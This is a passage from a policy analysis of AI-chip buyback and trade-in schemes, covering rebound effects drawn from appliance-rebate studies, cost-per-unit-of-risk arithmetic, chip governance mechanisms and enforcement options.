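The economists checked this against the electricity bills of more than 25 million Mexican households. They compared each participant's use before and after the replacement with that of nearby non-participants over the same months. Replacing a refrigerator cut a household's electricity use by 8%, about a quarter of the forecast saving, while replacing an air conditioner increased electricity use.

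Their earlier draft, *The Economics of Household Energy Efficiency* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2012), estimated that replacing a refrigerator saved 134 kilowatt-hours a year, while replacing an air conditioner increased use by 92, nearly all of it in the summer. The scheme paid about $0.30 for each kilowatt-hour it saved, roughly three times the average price households paid for electricity.

Air conditioner use rose because cooling became cheaper. A refrigerator runs all day whatever it costs, but a family that can't afford to cool its home all summer will run a more efficient machine for longer. New models were also quieter and easier to control. If a new machine needs a fraction k of the old one's electricity for the same cooling, and the household uses u times as much cooling, the household's electricity use for cooling is multiplied by k × u. A household whose new machine needs 30% less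 electricity saves nothing if it uses 43% more cooling.

Rebound explains much less of the refrigerator shortfall. New refrigerators were often larger, and some dispensed ice through the door. Two more cubic feet add about 20 kilowatt-hours a year and an ice dispenser about 80, so both together would explain less than a third of the missing 347 kilowatt-hours. Davis and colleagues suspect that some of the old refrigerators were broken or working badly, although the rules required working ones. The shops that checked them also profited from the sale, as with the Californian contractors who made false refrigerator claims. Almost 70% of the surrendered refrigerators were only 10 to 14 years old, so they wasted less electricity than the forecasts assumed.

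### Appliance rebates in the United States

The United States spent about $300 million on a looser scheme after the 2008 financial crisis. States paid rebates on appliances with the government's Energy Star label for efficient models, and most did not require buyers to surrender an old appliance. *Consumers’ Response to State Energy Efficient Appliance Rebate Programs* (Houde and Aldy, 2017) uses a large retailer's sales records to compare states before, during and after their rebate periods.

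They found that 70% of the people who claimed a rebate would have bought a labelled appliance in the same period anyway, and another 15% to 20% had only shifted their purchase by a few weeks. The refrigerators people bought during the rebate period were officially rated to use only about 2 kilowatt-hours a year less than those bought before it. Each kilowatt-hour saved cost the government between $0.21 and $1.10. These figures use the manufacturers' ratings, so they would not reflect any change in how much people used the appliances.

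The Energy Star label also encouraged buyers to choose bigger models. Its limit on electricity use is higher for larger refrigerators, so a large model can qualify when a small one that uses the same amount does not. Some buyers used the rebate to buy a better model that consumed more electricity.

A chip trade-in could make the same mistake if it required only that the new chip have a governance mechanism. Owners would choose the most powerful chip that qualified. The Mexican scheme tried to prevent this kind of upgrade by allowing a new refrigerator to be at most two cubic feet larger than the old one, though it relied on shops to enforce the limit. A limit on chip speed would be easier to enforce, because every model has a published speed.

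### Exchanging 1,000 A100s

Data-centre chips already run for most of the day, so owners can't run them for much longer. Chip rebound would come mainly from the replacement's greater speed. Nvidia lists peak speeds of 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the A100, 1,979 trillion for the H100 and 4,500 trillion for the B200. It also advertises figures twice as high, which rely on a shortcut for data with many zeros. The three chips draw up to 400, 700 and 1,000 watts respectively.

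Suppose an owner hands in 1,000 A100s with 80 GB of memory each, and manufacturers sell governed chips that match the H100 and B200. The table shows what the owner would have under different exchange rules.

| Exchange rule | New chips | Computing capacity compared with before | Power for the chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | none | 1 | 400 kW | 185 days |
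| One for one, H100 | 1,000 | 3.2 times | 700 kW | 58 days |
| One for one, B200 | 1,000 | 7.2 times | 1,000 kW | 26 days |
| Equal memory, B200 | 444 | 3.2 times | 444 kW | 58 days |
| Equal power, B200 | 400 | 2.9 times | 400 kW | 64 days |
| Equal computing, B200 | 139 | 1 | 139 kW | 185 days |

A one-for-one exchange for B200s would multiply the owner's computing capacity by seven. Whether that makes the world safer depends on how much danger the governance mechanism removes. Suppose danger is proportional to computing capacity, the exchange multiplies capacity by x, and the mechanism removes a share e of the danger from each unit. The danger left, compared with before, is x(1 − e). The trade reduces danger only if

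e > 1 − 1/x

The arithmetic is the same as for the air conditioners. If owners exchange their chips one-for-one for B200s, the mechanism has to remove at least 86% of the danger from each new chip to keep the total danger from rising. If the new chips draw the same total power as the old ones, it has to remove at least 65%. If they provide the same total computing, any mechanism that works at all reduces the danger.

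Danger isn't strictly proportional to capacity. If a dangerous training run takes 10^24 FLOP, the old A100s could already finish one in under three weeks, so faster chips add less danger than the formula implies. If it takes 10^27 FLOP, 1,000 B200s would still need seven years. Rebound matters most between these two sizes, where a faster cluster cuts a run from half a year to a month.

Matching the old chips' computing power also costs the scheme far less than replacing them one for one. At the earlier price of $26,000 per H100-equivalent, the owner would want about $8.2 million for the 1,000 A100s. The 139 B200s needed to match them cost $7 million at the assumed list price of $50,000 each, and an owner who values each at $60,000 because of the shortage would consider them worth $8.3 million. An owner who discounted governed chips by 10% would want another $700,000. Replacing the A100s with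 1,000 B200s would cost $50 million.

Some owners would still refuse a trade that matches only their computing power. The 139 B200s have less than a third of the A100s' total memory, and a company that keeps many open models loaded at once may need the memory more than the speed. Matching the memory would take 444 B200s, which have more than three times the A100s' computing power.

The exchange rule also limits only the chips the scheme provides. Replacing 1,000 A100s with 139 B200s frees about 260 kilowatts, enough to run 260 more B200s, which the owner could buy separately. To limit the owner's total capacity, officials would have to write a cap into the contract, and a growing cloud company would probably reject it.

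There are two reasons not to attribute all of this growth to the scheme. First, many owners would have bought new chips anyway, just as most of the American rebate claimants would have bought without the rebate. If seven in ten owners would have, the scheme caused only three-tenths of the extra capacity. Second, while factories are selling every chip they can make, a B200 that goes to a trade-in customer is one that another buyer doesn't get, so in the short run the scheme changes who holds the chips but not the world's total. This second reason weakens once supply catches up, because the subsidy then creates demand that manufacturers can meet.

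Davis and colleagues also point out that rebound benefits the people who experience it, since Mexican families got cooler homes. A university that gets seven times the computing for medical research also benefits. Extra computing on governed chips is a problem only to the extent that the governance mechanism still allows dangerous uses.

### What a location check would show

Location checks, the mechanism closest to deployment, would do little to prevent most dangerous uses. If a company in Ohio traded 1,000 A100s for 1,000 B200s with location checks and then secretly trained a prohibited model on them, it would pass every check because the chips would still be in Ohio. Against that danger e is zero, and the trade would have given the company a cluster seven times as fast.

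Location checks are meant to counter smuggling, and they should help. In Tavenner's October 2026 interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers, said they favour pings because physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of the more than 10 million scenarios they simulated. He expects pings to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but he says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

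Even an accurate location may not identify the user. In August 2026, Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or a training cluster with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale. CSET's findings are evidence against that claim, but they don't show that a chip's location identifies its user.

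Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program has the same limit. It shows which chip is in which building, which is useful for a register, but it doesn't show what the customer is computing.

### How ready the stronger mechanisms are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), by Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype. The table covers the mechanisms that matter most for a trade-in.

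| Mechanism | What an outside party would learn or control | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the building | Which chips are there on the day | Deployable now |
| Cloud billing records | How many chip-hours each customer uses | Deployable now |
| Location pings, in software | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term |
| Chip register | Each chip's history from factory to destruction | Near-term |
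| Proof from secure zones of what software ran | Whether the owner ran a required test or a banned program | Requires R&D |
| Usage meter on the chip | How many operations the chip has done | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licence or off-switch | Whether the chip keeps working | Requires R&D |
| Joint approval by several governments | Whether a large training run can start | Speculative |

The ratings come from a review of published work, and Ansari took the more cautious view when sources disagreed, so they could understate chipmakers' unpublished progress. But they are consistent with the products on sale and with CSET's preference for pings and inspections. Ansari cites an estimate that a ping network would cost less than $1 million over several years, which seems optimistic compared with CSET's assessment.

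A usage meter would come closer to what regulators want. The H100 already has counters that track operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter if the owner wants to cheat. A more secure meter would need its own protected circuits. Even a perfect meter would measure only how much computing the chip did. Adapting an existing model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it, so a dangerous adaptation could look like ordinary work.

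An expiring licence would let a regulator act on what it learned. One design Ansari describes would slow a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its licence ran out. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to switch on, which suggests that licensing is commercially workable. The politics are harder, because few governments would want their companies to depend on chips that another country could disable. Foreign owners would probably demand more money to accept a chip with an off-switch than one with a location check.

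A governance mechanism doesn't have to withstand every attack. Ansari argues that for commercial owners and criminal groups, it is enough to make cheating cost more than compliance. If the owner is a state, tampering should leave traces that inspectors can find. A modest mechanism might therefore be enough for the ordinary companies and universities that are most likely to volunteer.

For the next few years, much of the governance in a "governed" chip would have to come from the contract. A cloud company that accepted subsidised chips could agree to identify its customers, keep its billing records for inspectors and report any customer who approached a set number of chip-hours. Ansari rates customer identity checks as near-term, though a customer could still divide its work among several companies. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists methods that governments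 could introduce in about a year. The same terms could apply to an owner who kept the old chips, without adding any computing capacity.

### Waiting for a better chip

A government that runs a trade-in early risks paying twice. If it hands out chips in 2027 that have only location checks, and chips with reliable meters appear in 2031, the 2027 chips will probably still be running. Officials would then have a second generation of inadequately governed chips to replace.

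Both published timetables run to several years. Ansari repeats an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, which would take four more years to spread widely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) allows one to four years to add such features to all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced training, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. Onni Aarne contributed to both estimates, so they aren't independent.

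A long wait is also risky, because production of advanced chips may spread to more companies before the mechanisms are ready, leaving governments with fewer ways to require them. Ansari expects the mechanisms to take about as long to develop as chip production stays this concentrated.

Refitting old servers would avoid part of the problem. Petrie and Aarne explain that features built into the chip can't be added to existing hardware, but a company could replace a server's network card with one that supervises what passes through it. They think outside companies might be able to build such a card, whereas changes to firmware would need substantial help from the chip's designers. But an owner can remove an added part more easily than a built-in one.

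A refit doesn't increase the owner's computing capacity, so x is 1 in the formula and even a weak mechanism reduces the danger. To match a refit that removes 30% of the danger, a one-for-one exchange for B200s would need a mechanism that removes 90%.

If a government wants to replace chips before the stronger mechanisms are ready, it could at least require replacements that can accept later updates. The firmware licences mentioned earlier would be one such update, although Petrie and Aarne warn that physical attacks could defeat them on some chips. Owners would have to agree in advance to install the update, and a deposit would give them a reason to do it.

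### Owners who buy ungoverned chips elsewhere

In a cash buyback, the owner chooses the replacement. The $8.2 million for 1,000 A100s would buy about 335 used H100 modules at $24,500 each. Those modules would provide slightly more computing capacity than the owner gave up, and none would have a governance mechanism.

Such a purchase doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit. If the owner buys used H100s, somebody else has to give them up, and the world still has 1,000 fewer A100s. Buying new ungoverned chips is worse because manufacturers can then replace what the scheme removed, as in the earlier model of gun makers.

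The effect of the money itself is debatable. A profitable cloud company can borrow to buy any chips that will earn more than they cost, so a government cheque may not change its plans. But it still has a reason to replace the A100s it surrenders, because it has customers to serve. A small company that can't borrow might use the cash to make a purchase it otherwise couldn't. Houde and Aldy found some evidence of a similar effect among American households, with generous rebates leading people to choose larger appliances.

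A partial trade-in allows a less obvious kind of rebound. Suppose an owner exchanges half of its 2,000 A100s for 139 governed B200s. It can move all the work that inspectors might ask about to the B200s, which would then have perfect records, and use the remaining 1,000 A100s for anything else. A scheme should therefore require owners to declare every AI chip they hold, and pay the full amount only if they surrender the rest or open them to inspection.

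Officials could also require owners to report new purchases for several years and repay the money if they hide one. That would work on companies with accounts and a reputation to protect, but much less well on buyers who already get their chips through intermediaries. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including through university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. One importer that American officials were already examining had brought in $4.6 billion of chips. A holder in China who took the cash could go back to the same suppliers.

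Some replacements would come from manufacturers the scheme can't reach, because an American rule can bind Nvidia and AMD but not Huawei. Of the studies Ansari reviews, one finds that Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in important areas, while another reports that some domestic chips are approaching recent Western designs. Another study finds that very strict export controls can encourage a rival to develop its own chips faster.

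A buyback that removed smuggled Nvidia chips from China could have a similar effect on a small scale by sending their former owners to Huawei. Huawei may not be able to make more chips right away, so at first those buyers would mostly take chips from other Chinese customers. But if the extra demand helped pay for new factories, the scheme would have replaced chips that a future American rule might reach, for example through firmware, with chips it could never reach.

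## Cost per unit of risk removed

A buyback loses some of its value at every step. Some owners hand in broken chips, or chips they were about to scrap, or chips that were never dangerous, and some spend the money on new ungoverned ones. These losses multiply, so a scheme that loses a modest share at each step can end up delivering very little. One formula combines them:

Cost per unit of risk removed = (m + a) / (g × A × r × s)

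One unit of risk is the danger that the average chip without governance features poses over the rest of its working life. Estimating each term in the cost per unit of risk removed requires a different kind of evidence.

- m is the payment for each chip and a is the cost of running the scheme. Resale prices inform m, and the accounts of past schemes inform a. Running costs added about 3.5% to the payments in the 2009 American car scheme and 19% in Australia's gun buyback.
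- g is the share of surrendered chips that are genuine and working. The evidence comes from audits and function tests.
- A is additionality, measured here as the share of an average chip's remaining life that the payment prevents. Car schemes are the best guide. The cars sold in the Delaware scheme had only about two-fifths of the average old car's life left, which gives 0.4.
- r is the risk weight, meaning how dangerous a surrendered chip is in a year of use compared with the average ungoverned chip. Comparisons of surrendered guns with crime guns are the nearest equivalent.
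- s is the share of the removed risk that does not return through rebound. The evidence comes from records of what people did afterwards, such as the Mexican electricity bills.

Suppose a government pays $20,000 for an H100 in card form, which sells for less than the server module in the earlier examples, and spends $2,000 on inspecting, moving and destroying it. Of the surrendered chips, 95% are genuine and working. Additionality is 0.6, the risk weight is 0.3, and 20% of the benefit is lost to rebound. The cost per unit is then

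$22,000 / (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8) = about $161,000

That is about seven times the apparent cost of $22,000. Nobody has measured any of the four shares for chips, so the values are illustrative.

### Which term matters most

Because the four shares multiply together, halving any one doubles the cost. The more uncertain a term is, the more it matters. The table changes one term at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

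| Term | Favourable value | Cost per unit | Unfavourable value | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment plus running cost | $18,000 | $132,000 | $35,000 | $256,000 |
| Genuine and working | 0.99 | $154,000 | 0.5 | $306,000 |
| Additionality | 0.9 | $107,000 | 0.4 | $241,000 |
| Risk weight | 1 | $48,000 | 0.07 | $689,000 |
| Not lost to rebound | 1 | $129,000 | 0.25 | $515,000 |

With all five favourable values together, a unit costs about $20,000. With all five unfavourable values, it costs $10 million.

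The risk weight matters most by far. Its value of 0.07 comes from the hypothetical country with 100 chips, where a $10,000 offer attracted only idle chips. Officials have less control over the risk weight than over the other terms, because the tests that screen out harmless chips also tend to exclude smuggled ones.

The share of genuine chips is easier to control. It could fall to 0.5, as the genuine share did among the Californian refrigerator replacements, if inspectors profited from passing bad claims. Owners might also submit fakes. Avellar describes the American indictment of three men linked to Supermicro, who allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers. Inspectors who only read labels might approve payment for such replicas, but they would reject them if they switched on each chip and checked its factory key.

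Only rebound can make the benefit negative. In a trade-in, the net share of danger removed, s, equals 1 − x(1 − e), where x is the owner's new computing capacity divided by the old and e is the share of danger that the governance mechanism removes. If e is 0.8 and the owner's capacity stays the same, s is 0.8. With the same e, swapping A100s one for one for B200s makes x 7.2 and s about −0.44, so the government would be paying to increase the danger.

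The terms also affect one another. Raising the offer in the 100-chip country from $10,000 to $20,000 brings in chips that people are using, which increases the risk weight from 0.07 to 0.38. With the same $2,000 running cost and the other shares unchanged, the cost per unit of risk removed falls from nearly $380,000 to about $126,000.

Using averages can also mislead, because idle chips tend to be both harmless and close to retirement. Suppose half the surrendered chips have an additionality of 0.9 and a risk weight of 0.5, and the other half have values of 0.3 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.3, but multiplying the two terms for each chip and then averaging gives 0.24 instead of 0.18. The cost per unit drops from $161,000 to about $121,000. Officials should record both terms for each chip.

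### Comparing three designs

The table compares a flat voluntary offer, a tiered offer and a ban with compensation in the 100-chip country, using invented figures. It keeps the earlier values for g, A and s, and assumes a running cost of $2,000 per chip. The tiered offer pays $41,000 for each chip in a cluster and $20,000 for each of the others. The ban pays $10,000 for each surrendered chip and fines owners $100,000 for each one that inspectors find. Inspections cost $400,000 if they have a 10% chance of finding a hidden chip, and $1 million if they have a 25% chance.

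| Design | Government spending | Share of danger in the chips collected | Cost per unit to the budget | Cost per unit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat offer of $20,000 | $1.76 million | 31% | $126,000 | $60,000 |
| Flat offer of $41,000 | $4.3 million | 100% | $94,000 | $37,000 |
| Tiered offer | $3.04 million | 100% | $67,000 | $37,000 |
| Ban, 10% chance of discovery | $1.36 million | 38% | $80,000 | $77,000 |
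| Ban, 25% chance of discovery | $2.2 million | 100% | $48,000 | $59,000 |

The voluntary schemes cost society less than they cost the budget because part of each payment is a transfer. If an owner values a chip at $15,000 and receives $20,000, the extra $5,000 moves from taxpayers to the owner and does not make the country poorer. Society loses the $15,000 of useful work the chip would have done, plus the cost of running the scheme.

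This is why the flat offer of $41,000 and the tiered offer cost society the same amount. They remove the same chips, and the extra $1.26 million in the flat offer only makes some owners richer. But taxes also discourage work and investment. If that costs the economy 25 cents per tax dollar, the flat offer costs society $60,000 a unit and the tiered offer $54,000.

The effective ban costs the government less than any other design because owners bear part of the loss, giving up chips worth $1.48 million to them for $1 million. It costs society more than the tiered offer because it also needs inspectors. Some people would count less of the owners' loss. If a chip is worth $40,000 to somebody because it lets them do what the government wants to prevent, losing that value is arguably not a cost.

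Each design depends on assumptions that may not hold. The tiered offer works only if all the dangerous chips are in clusters, brokers don't assemble clusters to collect the premium, and every owner would sell at some price. The ban works only if hidden chips are likely enough to be found, because owners who value their chips at $40,000 will hide them if the chance of discovery is below about 21%. Under the ban, owners also could not lawfully spend the money on more ungoverned chips, so less risk would return, an advantage the table leaves out.

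### What a unit of risk is worth

Australia could compare its cost per life saved with an accepted value of a life, and economists could compare the car scheme's cost per ton with a carbon price. There is no accepted price for the danger of one AI chip, but solving the formula in reverse gives the amount of danger that would justify the cost.

If removing the danger of one H100-equivalent is worth $161,000, removing the danger of all 20.2 million would be worth about $3.25 trillion. If a disaster would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of world output, paying $161,000 a unit makes sense only when the existing ungoverned chips carry more than about a 3.3% chance of causing one. At a chance of 0.1%, a government should pay no more than about $5,000 a unit.

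Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Someone who accepts that estimate and attributes a third of the risk to chips already sold would find $161,000 cheap. Others will find both assumptions far too high. Even a careful evaluation of a buyback could not settle this disagreement, because it would measure only the terms in the formula.

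### Why danger may not fall chip by chip

The calculation so far assumes that removing a tenth of the chips removes a tenth of the danger. In practice, a holder needs a certain number of chips to do something harmful, so selling a few may not reduce the danger. Under Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, for example, an owner with 40 H100s who sells 10 is still well above the limit, while an owner with 20 who sells 4 is no longer above it. At $22,000 a chip, bringing the smaller cluster down to the limit costs $88,000. Bringing down the larger one costs $528,000, and its owner stays above the limit until the last of the 24 excess chips is sold.

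Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because few individuals own that many and partly because smaller clusters would be too hard to find. They say the number might have to fall to 8. Their limit applies to memory as well as speed, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes. Seventeen A100s with 80 gigabytes each exceed that, although they do only about as much computing as five H100s. A university with 64 such A100s would have to surrender 48, whereas a limit on speed alone would require it to surrender 14. At the earlier price of about $8,200 each, buying the 48 would cost about $394,000.

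The limit is also meant to make a prohibited training run too slow to be worthwhile. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to finish a run at half their peak speed. Their plan would require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. The last column of the table divides the time for 10^24 FLOP by 27, to show the effect of three years in which better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year.

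| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to match that 10^24 run three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | 14 months |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 27 days |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 10 hours |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 1 hour |

Sixteen chips is a reasonable limit on cluster size today, but within three years a cluster that size could do in a month what now takes two years. A scheme that bought enough chips to shrink clusters to 16 would later have to buy the remaining chips too, unless governments also restricted research into better algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose.

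### How fast the dangerous size is shrinking

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (margin of error 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a factor of 3 to 60 a year.

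A hidden cluster may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may come from developers' computing budgets, which have grown about 4.1-fold a year, rather than from a steady flow of new ideas. If some improvements help only in large training runs, an owner with 16 chips could not benefit from them.

Aarne and Petrie agree that defenders also gain from progress. They conclude that rules need to govern only the most advanced capabilities at any given time and can let older ones spread. If they are right, small clusters would have a lower risk weight.

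Progress also limits how much time a partial buyback can gain. The number of dangerous clusters that hidden chips could form is the number of chips divided by the cluster size needed. If that size shrinks to a third each year, a scheme that collects a share c of the hidden chips delays the growth in possible clusters by

ln(1/(1 − c)) / ln 3 years

Collecting 10% of the chips gains about five weeks, collecting half gains under eight months, and collecting 90% gains just over two years. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the last few chips, which voluntary schemes are worst at collecting.

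### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the computing threshold at which a policy stops working. They divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from being misused, keeping new chips out of unmonitored hands, and finding capacity already hidden. The first two tasks do not get much harder as the threshold falls, because inspectors can monitor each chip and only a few factories make new ones. Finding hidden capacity becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

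Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every one in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power 10,000 H100s use, and missed all four that drew less. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. However, sites that owners deliberately hide could be harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

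Payment might be worth considering for sites below the breaking point of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors can usually find larger sites, so buying their chips wastes money. Owners of smaller sites have more reason to think they can hide, and offering money is one of the few ways to get them to come forward.

This range will widen. A dangerous project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would shrink to the breaking point in about two years if the number of chips it needs fell by a factor of 3 each year, and in seven months if it fell by a factor of 60. At the slowest rate in the language-model study, it would take four years. A government could use that time to set up a register and an inspection service, which need to exist before small clusters become dangerous.

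Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run, so bringing clusters down to 16 chips would not stop anybody from using a dangerous model already in the wrong hands. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a violator does forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then trains on a large monitored one. Inspectors could look for signs of that research in the training run. Checking for the research on the chips that run models would give high confidence only if inspectors covered virtually every cluster.

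### Other uses of the money

The cheapest alternative is to wait for old chips to go out of use, as Gomes in effect recommends. But chips rarely wear out, and an owner with a secret purpose will not retire one just because it has stopped making money.

Better algorithms strengthen the case for waiting. If each chip-hour becomes three times as useful every year, an H100 with six years left will do only about 1% of its effective work in the first two. Buying the chip two years from now would prevent the other 99% for less than half of today's price. But the earlier objections still apply, since the critical period may come before then and the chip may have changed hands.

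Avellar estimates that firmware letting old chips answer location checks would cost under $1 million to develop, and that the network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even at the top of that range, covering a million chips for five years would cost about $64 each. Location checks don't stop owners from misusing chips without moving them, but if they removed just 0.3% of the average chip's danger, they would cost about $21,000 per unit of risk removed, compared with $161,000 for the buyback. Scher and colleagues suggest combining the update with essential security patches, so that owners who skipped it would leave their systems exposed, though an owner with something to hide might accept that.

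Adding a supervising processor to old servers would do more. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Nobody has published a price for this refit. If it removed 30% of a chip's danger, with the same additionality and risk weight as the buyback, it would be better value than the buyback if it cost less than about $8,250 a chip in total. The owner keeps a working chip, so most of that money could go toward hardware and installation.

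Subsidised hosting also keeps the chips in use. For about the first six and a half years, moving an H100 for $2,000 and paying the owner's full hosting bill of about $3,100 a year would cost less in total than buying the chip. The cost to society would be much lower, because somebody would have paid for the space and power anyway. The main weakness is that an owner who values secrecy would refuse. Hosting suits small companies and universities that would hardly notice whether their chips were on site or in another city.

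Barnett recommends preventing the problem by limiting direct sales to small buyers and giving them remote access to large data centres instead. Gomes, who prefers building governance into the chips, expects subsidised access to monitored cloud services to keep more users visible to auditors, though people determined to avoid oversight would go elsewhere. Cloud access does not remove chips that small buyers already own, but a government paying to collect scattered chips should at least avoid subsidising new ones.

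Tracking new exports is cheap for the government. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost the federal government about $12 million through 2031. At $161,000 a unit, the same money would buy about 75 units of risk reduction. The estimate excludes companies' compliance costs, and the bill would do little about old chips inside the United States.

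A larger enforcement budget might reduce the risk from existing chips more than buybacks would. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has asked for $450 million for 2027. That would buy about 20,000 H100s at $22,000 each, or 0.1% of the world's capacity. Some of it could instead pay for what Avellar calls random return requests, in which officials name a few chips by serial number and give the owner a day or two to send them to an American embassy. If an owner has secretly sold a tenth of a large fleet, asking for 30 chips at random has a 96% chance of including at least one that is missing. The requests depend on a register of who owns which chips, which Aarne and Petrie expect to cost little.

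### Which owners are worth paying

Payment looks best for owners who hold between 16 and about 1,000 H100-equivalents, have little use for them and are unlikely to accept monitoring. These include failed start-ups, dealers with loose modules and universities closing a cluster. Their chips may pose little danger where they are, but are likely to end up with someone officials cannot identify. The largest cloud companies are poor candidates because inspectors can easily find them and their chips are expensive.

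The best time to pay is when an identifiable owner is about to sell to an unknown buyer. Suppose the government matches the $24,500 resale price of an H100 server module and spends another $2,000 per module on running the scheme. If 99% of the chips work, additionality is 0.9, the risk weight is 1 and s is 0.8, each unit of risk removed costs about $37,000, less than a quarter of the earlier figure.

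The risk weight of 1 may be too high. When a government takes chips out of an open market, the price rises slightly and the buyer least willing to pay goes without. That buyer is more likely to be an ordinary company than a secret project. With a risk weight of 0.3, the cost returns to about $124,000. Requiring brokers to report whom they sell to would raise the risk weight more than a higher payment would, because officials could then bid only for chips headed to buyers they cannot identify.

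Buybacks would remove the most risk by reaching owners who want their chips for a secret project, but these owners are the least likely to sell. In these cases, money is probably better spent on rewards for people who report hidden clusters. The technicians who run a cluster may be much easier to persuade than its owner. A $1 million reward that exposes a cluster of 100 H100s would cost $10,000 per chip, less than half the price of buying them.
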